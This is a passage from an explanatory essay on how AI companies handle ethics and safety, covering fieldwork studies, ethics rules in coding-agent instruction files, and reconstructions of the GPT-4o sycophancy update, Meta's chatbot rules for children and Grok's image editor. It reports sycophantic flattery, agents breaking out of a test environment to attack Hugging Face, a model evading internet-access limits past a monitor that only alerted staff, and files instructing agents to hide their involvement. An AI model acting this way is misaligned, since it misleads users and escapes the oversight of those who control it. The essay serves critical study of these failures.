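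### Forms completed after the work

A company can try to prevent such oversights by making teams fill in an assessment. In 2023, Nahar, Yang and colleagues watched this process at a technology organisation that wanted help with responsible AI. They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours in total, and interviewed staff (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 2025).

The organisation had a governance team that wrote templates, trained data scientists and coached them individually. Even so, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that this team attended. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its assessment after the work, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns,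 immediately answered that there were none.

The late assessment is a clear case of decoupling. It would be hard to spot in the organisation's records because it might look just like an assessment that had changed a design. An auditor could compare the date of each assessment with the date the team settled its design.

These observations also complicate the claim that engineers know the risks and only lack power. The data scientists had guidance and encouragement, but they didn't think responsible AI applied to them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and that people therefore dismiss it when a project involves neither. In a later study of 29 practitioners, the researchers used AI to write surprising stories about severe harm from each participant's own system. Participants who read these stories spent about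 ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, though they did so in a research session with no client waiting.

The researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, which they couldn't record. But this organisation had asked for help, and people usually behave better when watched, so data scientists at a less interested company would probably do no better.

For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a startup with about ten people in development and related jobs. Jarvers was the startup's AI governance officer, and an employee can see more than a visitor. In a workshop, the developers discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. They prioritized those that helped users or their own work, and thought they already met some others. Requirements that mainly let somebody verify their work seemed to them like box-ticking. How seriously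 developers take a rule may therefore depend on whom they think it serves.

Jarvers had organised the process under study, which could make its results look better, so an outside researcher helped run the workshop. The paper also cites fieldwork in three AI startups, where Ruster and Davis found that principles and practice keep reshaping each other. If that is right, a single workshop or assessment will soon be out of date.

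### A chatbot team short of experts

Published fieldwork inside companies' generative AI teams seems scarce, but a study of a university team is a partial substitute. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, followed three developers for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 while they built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team, observed it for 70.8 hours and had access to its messages.

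The developers wanted teaching experts to supply model conversations and judge the chatbot's answers. The experts grew tired of the repetitive work, and some were uneasy about putting their knowledge into training data. When expert data ran short, the team used augmentation to turn a small set of examples into a larger one. It also combined the experts' judgements with its own and with scores from another language model.

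These choices saved time but made the chatbot depend less on people who knew about teaching. A language model that grades another model can make the same errors, so bad advice may get a good score. The team had no competitor to beat, which suggests that a shortage of expert time is enough to cause such compromises. Commercial deadlines would probably add to them.

### Designers who make ethics look like ordinary work

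Some ethical work is hard to observe because the people doing it disguise it. Wong (2020), in *Values by Design Imaginaries*, studied user experience designers and researchers at large technology companies who were already interested in social values. Wong visited several offices, but company secrecy made it difficult to watch them at work, so the study had to rely on interviews, most about an hour long, and on public events in the San Francisco Bay Area where designers met.

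These designers tried to change their companies as well as their products. For example, a designer might express a concern as a metric, recruit more varied people for user research, or quote the company's stated values to justify a new kind of project.

Wong's *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* calls such tactics soft because they rely on the industry's own reasoning. One risk is that the ethical reason goes unrecorded. If a designer on the repair line justified an early option to speak to a person only by citing abandoned calls, a later team might remove it without knowing that it also protects non-native speakers. Wong couldn't follow the products, so the interviews can't show how often such tactics worked.

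*From the "Vacuum Chamber"*, a University of Maryland thesis, draws on three months of observing designers at work in a large Chinese e-commerce company. The company split design into separate, specialised tasks, and designers lost control of the user's experience as a whole. The thesis is about decision-making power in general, but it suggests that soft resistance has a limit, because a designer may win an argument about one screen and have no say over the next.

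### How companies control access

Researchers need a company's permission to observe work inside it, and confidentiality agreements limit even what employees can say in interviews. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers could interview only 12 practitioners, and some refused to answer certain questions because of such agreements.

The researchers who gained access to companies had something to offer. Passi and Barocas offered a data scientist's labour, Jarvers was an employee, and Nahar and colleagues gave advice. In return for access, they also accepted conditions. At Jarvers's startup, the chief technology officer approved the research and helped choose who attended the workshop.

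A company that expects to look bad has little reason to let researchers in, so fieldwork probably overrepresents companies that are curious about responsible AI or confident in their own practice. None of these studies took place inside an identified frontier laboratory, where a visitor might see trade secrets as well as ethical disputes.

### Standing instructions to coding agents

Researchers don't need a company's permission to read public code. Developers keep a project's code and its history in a repository, and many now add files of standing instructions for coding agents, which write and change software. A common one is AGENTS.md, a plain text file. It mostly contains practical instructions, such as how to run the tests, but developers can also use it to limit what the agent does. Other files, called skills, each give instructions for one kind of task.

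These files matter more as agents write more of the code. A programmer who cares about blind users can make each screen accessible while writing it, but if an agent writes the screens, someone has to put accessibility in its instructions or catch the omission afterwards. Including or omitting a single line can affect thousands of later changes. CarCorp's staff took several conversations to replace the goal of better leads with a score above 500. An agent could make the same substitution in minutes, without a meeting where someone might object.

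Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 repositories that seemed likely to contain ethical guidance and published six examples. One was an instruction to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives an agent little to act on. Another described a test that an agent can run and whose result a developer can check. It listed test names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and instructed the agent to look for different outcomes for people with the same qualifications.

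In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined how common such instructions are, using 40,079 instruction and settings files from 8,893 public repositories. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

| Principle | Share of files | Example of an instruction |
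|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Report failed and skipped steps |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make all text on the screen translatable |
| Contestability | 1.2% | List judgement calls so that the user can overrule them |
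| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options without steering the user towards one |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit proposed changes so that volunteer reviewers can keep up |

The language models' mistakes nearly cancel out. In checks against human judgements, about 85% of the files they flagged were relevant, and they found about 89% of the relevant ones. Correcting for both gives a share of about 38%. The broad definition affects the result more. It counts a rule about passwords as ethical even if the developer only wanted to avoid being hacked, so 38% is not the share of files written with ethics in mind.

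Gao and colleagues also read 702 samples from 679 of the files and found mostly concrete rules. One project, for example, limits each person's agents to ten proposed changes a day. Developers often complain that ethical principles are too abstract to use, so concrete rules are an improvement, but these rules leave things out. The fairness rules mainly covered languages, disabilities and plain wording, and none of the 93 fairness files they read dealt with discrimination. With a sample that size, the share that do could still be about 3%, or around 70 of the roughly 2,240 fairness files in the collection. The list of test names shows that rules about discrimination exist, but they must be rare.

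The instructions also mainly concern people who work on the code. In the samples, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or other contributors, and 20% mentioned the software's users or society. Of the 95 accountability files, 57 required human approval before the agent acted, but only 15 required a person to review the output. Someone who approves a plan in seconds may never see that the resulting code is faulty. Of the 15 files about crediting AI for its work, six worked against openness because they contained instructions for the agent to omit or remove signs of its involvement.

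### Whether agents follow the rules

An instruction in a text file does not force an agent to comply. The agent reads it along with code, messages and other material, some of which may contradict it. Developers can enforce some rules with software. A settings file can block a command, and a hook, a small program that runs automatically, can search each change for passwords. In one project, developers blocked a command that had repeatedly destroyed people's work. But settings, hooks and similar files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content, although the language models may have missed some rules written as code.

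Neither study tested whether agents obeyed the instructions. Treude and colleagues propose comparing agents' behaviour with and without the instructions. The repair company could add the rule "report missed urgent calls by accent for every new model", then give an agent the same 50 tasks with and without it. The company would have to check the figures as well as count the reports that include them, because an agent could base its figures on three non-native callers. A better rule would set a minimum number of calls for each accent group and a gap in miss rates at which the agent must stop and ask a person.

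### What each method misses

Gao and colleagues counted rules in thousands of projects, but they can't tell why a rule is missing. A developer may never have thought about discrimination, or may have put the test for it somewhere else. Many public projects are components that make no decisions about people, so such a test might be pointless there. Private companies may write quite different instructions for their own products.

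Passi and Barocas could explain why CarCorp changed its definition of a good lead, but they can't say how many companies make similar changes without noticing. Their explanation also depends on which conversations the researcher happened to hear.

A researcher inside a company could combine fieldwork with records left in code. Repositories keep old versions, so the researcher could find the day a rule appeared, ask the person who added it why, and check whether the agent's later work changed. At CarCorp, the code might have shown when the number 500 first appeared, and the field notes would have shown where it came from.

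## Three product launches reconstructed from documents

Researchers have rarely watched large AI companies make decisions about a launch, but outsiders can sometimes work out from documents what a company decided and why. Some companies publish post-mortems explaining what went wrong. Employees leak internal rules, lawsuits make old messages public, and reporters interview people who have left. These documents are biased, since a company chooses what goes into its post-mortem and the people suing it choose the messages that make it look worst. Post-mortems are also written with hindsight, whereas messages from before a launch record what people thought at the time.

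There are enough documents to try reconstructing three launches: an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's chatbots, and the image editor in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In each case, the company may have failed to foresee the harm, foreseen it but cared more about something else, or allowed it in a written rule.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so seriously bad advice to only one in 10,000 of them would have affected 50,000 people.

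The main source on the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post-mortem from 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found the first statement thin, but he compared the post-mortem to a good report on a system outage.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

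In this invented example, a user asks about putting all her savings into a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users would give them 4 and 9. If user ratings count for a share w of the total, the scores are:

honest answer: 8 × (1 − w) + 4 × w = 8 − 4w

flattering answer: 6 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer wins once w, the weight of user ratings, exceeds about 29%. Suppose two engineers each make a change that adds 15 percentage points to w. With either change alone, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.45. With both, it loses 6.8 to 6.9, although neither engineer saw a problem in testing.

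Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

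OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. This is a mild form of decoupling, since OpenAI had a rule but didn't test for it at launch.

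OpenAI then weighed the good results against the testers' unease and decided to launch, which it has since called the wrong decision. One flaw in the process was that user approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. A test of whether people like the answers can't easily detect that a model has learned to please them too much.

The post-mortem doesn't name who made the decision or mention a deadline, competitor or growth target. Its only hint of a commercial aim is that OpenAI's A/B tests track how much people use the product as well as how they rate it. Employees told Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that people in the test were more likely to return to the new version every day, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to validate users and keep them talking (*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT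 Users Lost Touch With Reality*, 2025). If they are right, the testers' warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, and the company had a clearer business reason to ignore it.

The company watched early usage for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

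The evidence of harm consists mostly of examples. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, Bloomberg described a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got ChatGPT to write affirmations about hunger. Because the user was testing the model, the example shows what it would do for someone at risk, but not that anyone was harmed.

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT coached their son. The chatbot had also given him links to expert help. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. The April update is the only mistake OpenAI has admitted, but it does not account for every harm linked to the model.

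A week after the launch, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce small changes more openly. These promises are evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong. Counting the later updates that testers managed to delay would show whether their judgement now has more influence on launches.

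### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

OpenAI had a principle but no test for it, whereas Meta's problem was in the rule itself. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The behavior it listed as acceptable included romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child.

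The document prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also noted that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable behaviour, so they marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate. But a contractor who follows them when training the model has no reason to mark down a romantic reply to a 14-year-old, so the model doesn't learn to avoid giving one.

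Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Ethics specialists often complain in interviews that they can only advise, and many want a formal say over products. At Meta, a senior specialist had a formal say, and the rule still passed. The available reporting doesn't establish who wrote the passage, whether anyone objected to it, or how carefully each department read it.

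Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were errors and conflicted with company policy, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He said such conversations should never have been allowed, and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

This may have been a mistake. Approvers may skim a 200-page document, and each of the departments that signed could have assumed that another had checked the part about children. But whoever wrote the passage had considered where to set the limit, because the document distinguishes between kinds of conversation with a child. The standards also set a firm limit elsewhere, suggesting that the chatbot respond to one sexualised request about Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

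The rules probably had something to do with keeping people interested. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) relates reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed for chatbots to be as engaging as possible. That may help explain why staff would write permissive rules, since a chatbot that keeps changing the subject is less fun to talk to. The reports don't prove that Zuckerberg knew about the passage on children.

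Meta had also received warnings before the Reuters report. US Senator Edward Markey had urged it in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that the chatbots would flirt or engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. Markey repeated his request after the Reuters report.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from 2024 that had become public through a child safety lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. In the messages, safety staff objected to romantic AI companions. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta responded that the state had picked its documents selectively.

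These messages are stronger evidence than an accusation in a complaint, because employees wrote them before there was a scandal to explain. But the remark about Zuckerberg is second-hand, and the messages are about the companions in general, not the approval of the standards. Evidence in court filings that staff raised a risk also doesn't necessarily show that Meta broke the law.

The harm is harder to establish than the rule, because a rulebook doesn't record how many children had such conversations or what happened to them. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) also describes Horwitz's reporting on a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to travel to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real person. He was an adult, so the passage about children can't have caused his death, but the case shows how completely a user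 can believe that a chatbot character is real.

Meta deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. It did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version. Later that month, it began training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers, and conceded that its earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). That concession differs slightly from calling the passages an error, because it suggests that the approved policy was also too weak.

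Deadlines explain little about Meta's rule on children, because a stricter sentence would have taken a few minutes to write and would not have delayed any launch. If Meta was making a trade-off at all, it was trading children's safety for a more engaging chatbot.

### Grok's image editor

xAI owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and built Grok into it. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI trying to make the chatbot more popular. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, report that he championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. They also obtained the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion character, which told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration.

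xAI also abandoned an ethical constraint on training. It had told several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 this had changed. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. In June, a post on X about Grok undressing real women got more than 27 million views. Apps for this purpose had existed since 2019, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* points out, so it was easy to predict what some users would ask for.

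Staff at X could also explain why their existing defences would fail. The network found most child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a picture Grok had just made wouldn't be in any database. Employees who wanted to raise such problems had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

xAI had few people to listen. Siddiqui and colleagues put its AI safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. Herald Business gives about six late in the year and fewer since. The team may have grown in between, or the sources may have counted different jobs, but either number is tiny for a product with millions of users.

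Three senior employees who worked on safety and model behaviour announced in December that they were leaving. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that, shortly before the scandal, Musk told a meeting he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. This account comes from one anonymous source. The broader claim that the company was loosening its limits is better supported, because it draws on documents and more than half a dozen former employees.

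In December, xAI merged its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could now reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to change her clothes, and get the result as a public post. Researchers at Copyleaks think the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Users almost immediately asked for similar pictures of women who hadn't consented. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

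Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used AI models to detect women and sexual content in 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

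The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had once sued, reached a higher figure of about three million. It included men and children, and counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000:

101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.5% of about 4.6 million images ≈ 23,000

Because the sample contained only 101 such images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging people's ages would widen that range. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different measure and found that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure isn't a count of sexualised images, so it doesn't contradict the lower one.

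X began restricting the feature on 8 January, more than a week into the surge. It first limited image generation on the social network to paying users, while the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it also led critics to say that the company was now charging for the abuse.

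On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Grok app would block such images only where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app.

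The restrictions also worked imperfectly. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in WIRED's June tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the kind of prompts that had produced sexualised deepfakes on Grok, while Google's Gemini gave mixed results.

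Musk said in January that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed the bug whenever someone tricked Grok. His account doesn't fit the evidence very well. Most of the complaints were about sexualised images, a broader category than naked ones, and users typically got them without tricks, by asking in plain words.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that software can check whether a picture contains a child, but the checks slow responses, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

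Meanwhile, X's head of product reported record engagement in early January, without mentioning the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December. eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* reports that Paris prosecutors suspect someone may have deliberately stoked the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. The growth is consistent with that suspicion but can't show intent, because a scandal also attracts curious people whether or not a company wants it. xAI later tried to hire more safety staff.

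Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January. As of 14 October it was still gathering evidence and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Davies (2026) reported in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* that French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X in May.

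The European Union's case is the most relevant to how companies make launch decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and to assess the risks of any new function with a critical impact before deploying it. The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X did this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

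In the legal analysis *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X was required to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

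### Unforeseen, outweighed or permitted

Of the three launches, the GPT-4o update caused the harm that comes closest to being unforeseen, but OpenAI knew about the general risk and had a warning about this particular model. It trusted its metrics over its testers. The repair team with a good overall miss rate and a worried tester faces much the same choice. OpenAI's mistake is easier to excuse if the testers had only a vague feeling than if they had said what the New York Times reported.

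Grok is the clearest case of a harm that people inside the company foresaw and leaders treated as less important than growth or freedom from censorship. Musk might reject that description, since he has long argued that AI companies restrict too much, and a person can believe that without a commercial motive. But objecting to censorship is a poor reason to let strangers digitally undress someone in public, and xAI's own acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, a rule Grok broke thousands of times a day.

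Only Meta, of the three, had a written rule permitting the behaviour, so some of the usual remedies wouldn't have worked. Better tests would have checked the chatbots against the standards, so one that flirted with a child could have passed. More staff to enforce the rule wouldn't have helped either. Someone with the power to change the standards had to read that page and object.

The companies' actions once they knew about the problems are more informative than their explanations. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, though this was fairly easy because it still had the previous model. Meta removed its passages when a reporter asked about them. xAI kept parts of the feature available for months after millions of images had made the harm obvious, so a failure of foresight can't explain that decision.

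### Hindsight and the launches nobody wrote about

Warnings look clearer once people know what happened. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

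The remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off is the sort of warning that seems more reliable after a failure. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about four of the faulty updates and 16 of the good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy is faulty one time in five. Reporters later write only about the faulty updates, and readers conclude that the testers are nearly always right.

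The company may still have good reason to heed them. Delaying all 20 updates would prevent four bad launches, so the policy is worthwhile if a delay does less than a fifth as much harm as a bad launch. Delaying a small change to a chatbot's personality by a week probably does far less harm than that. But nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because the company hasn't published how its testers felt about its other GPT-4o updates. It is also hard to tell whether those updates had made staff complacent, as the theory of normalisation of deviance would predict.

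Hindsight is less of a problem in judging Grok, because people had warned of the harm that later occurred, similar apps had caused it for years, and staff had already seen the requests. It is hardly a problem for Meta, since a reader of the standards could have objected to the rule without predicting what would happen.

A bigger problem is that all three launches were failures. People know about these decisions because something went wrong and reporters, prosecutors or the company itself then investigated. Nobody does the same for a launch that goes well. These cases can't establish that xAI's tiny safety team was to blame, because other companies with tiny safety teams may have released image editors without any scandal, and companies with large teams have had failures too. Three failures can show how a warning gets lost, but not how often companies listen to warnings or which features of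 a company make listening more likely.

Risk assessments written before launch would help with both problems if companies also kept the ones for launches that went well. An outsider could compare what staff expected with what happened, and staff couldn't change their predictions afterwards. The European rule at issue in the Grok case already requires such a document for some new functions, but it is much less useful if a platform can leave out its riskiest product.

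## Objections by staff at frontier laboratories

Employees of frontier laboratories see how their companies weigh speed against caution while managers can still change the decisions, but outsiders usually find out only after something has gone wrong. During 2026, a growing number of employees said publicly that their companies were being careless. The most detailed objection came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework.

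### Robinson's argument

Robinson explained his decision in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI has succeeded by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

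His main example came from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI strengthened its security, but the controls failed again. According to a Chinese summary of the essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a model in training got around its limits on internet access. OpenAI had designed the monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

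Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano thinks people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future. If so, Robinson argued, companies have to get things nearly right the first time. He wanted them to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

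*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company couldn't take enough care while it "sprints from one launch to the next". He had considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that everyone was too busy to think about big changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

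OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It was also tightening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI did hold back at least one model, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after it failed its safety tests. But the company didn't address Robinson's point about expertise, which it could have refuted by naming a few people who had worked on safety at an airline or a nuclear plant.

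### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI had made its best case for iterative deployment years earlier. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He argued that releasing successively better models gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. In *How We Think about Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company added that it no longer expected AI to become powerful in a single leap. It reasoned that if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

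The argument is strong for faults that are rare and hard to imagine in advance. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000. A team of five testers will probably never see it. If the company first releases the chatbot to 30,000 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets the dangerous advice, and on average three do. If the company notices and fixes the fault at this stage, it has endangered about three people, whereas a release to 100 million would have endangered about 10,000.

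Altman also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. Robinson thinks it has. He and OpenAI could therefore agree that iterative deployment was sensible for the early versions of ChatGPT and still disagree about today's models.

### Mistakes that a later version can't fix

Releasing a product and learning from it works best when the harm shows up quickly, starts small and ends when the company withdraws the product. The flattering version of GPT-4o came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and still had the previous model. The landlords' repair assistant would be easy to switch off, but the calls it misses look routine, so nobody would know to switch it off.

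Other harms continue after a company fixes the cause. xAI can stop Grok from making pictures that undress strangers, but it can't retrieve the ones people have already saved. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take them back from people who have downloaded them.

Thieves could also take weights that a company meant to keep. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Nobody can check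 this forecast of what AI could do against similar cases. But Robinson's argument holds even if the true chance is much lower, because a company can't learn from a failure that ends its control.

The Hugging Face attack is a slightly awkward example for Robinson, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. A company that kept all its models in the laboratory could have had the same accident, so the attack is weak evidence against releasing products in stages. But it does show that staged release offers less protection than it seems to, because limiting how many customers get a model doesn't stop it from attacking outsiders during testing.

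Robinson's claim about growing failures also depends on how fast companies learn:

expected harm = chance of a failure × harm if it happens

Suppose a company's first model has a 10% chance of a failure that would hurt 100 people, so the expected harm is 10 people. With each new model, the company halves the chance of failure, but a failure would hurt three times as many people. The expected harm rises to 15 people for the second model and 22.5 for the third, even though the company's safeguards are improving. If the number of people a failure would hurt grew by 50% with each model instead, the expected harm would fall to 7.5 and then 5.6. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the chance of failure falls or the potential harm grows for frontier models, which is a reason for caution when the harm could be permanent.

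### Are laboratories like nuclear plants?

A nuclear operator needs a regulator's permission before it starts a reactor, and engineers design the plant so that one broken pump doesn't cause a meltdown. This approach is meant to handle failures like the one in which an alarm didn't shut down OpenAI's model. A second, independent system could have cut the model's network connection.

Nuclear power and aviation became safer partly by trial and error. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and airlines have changed aircraft and training after many crashes. Both industries also study near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation, and pilots who report an unintentional mistake can often avoid a penalty. AI laboratories could copy these practices without waiting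 for a better theory of how models work.

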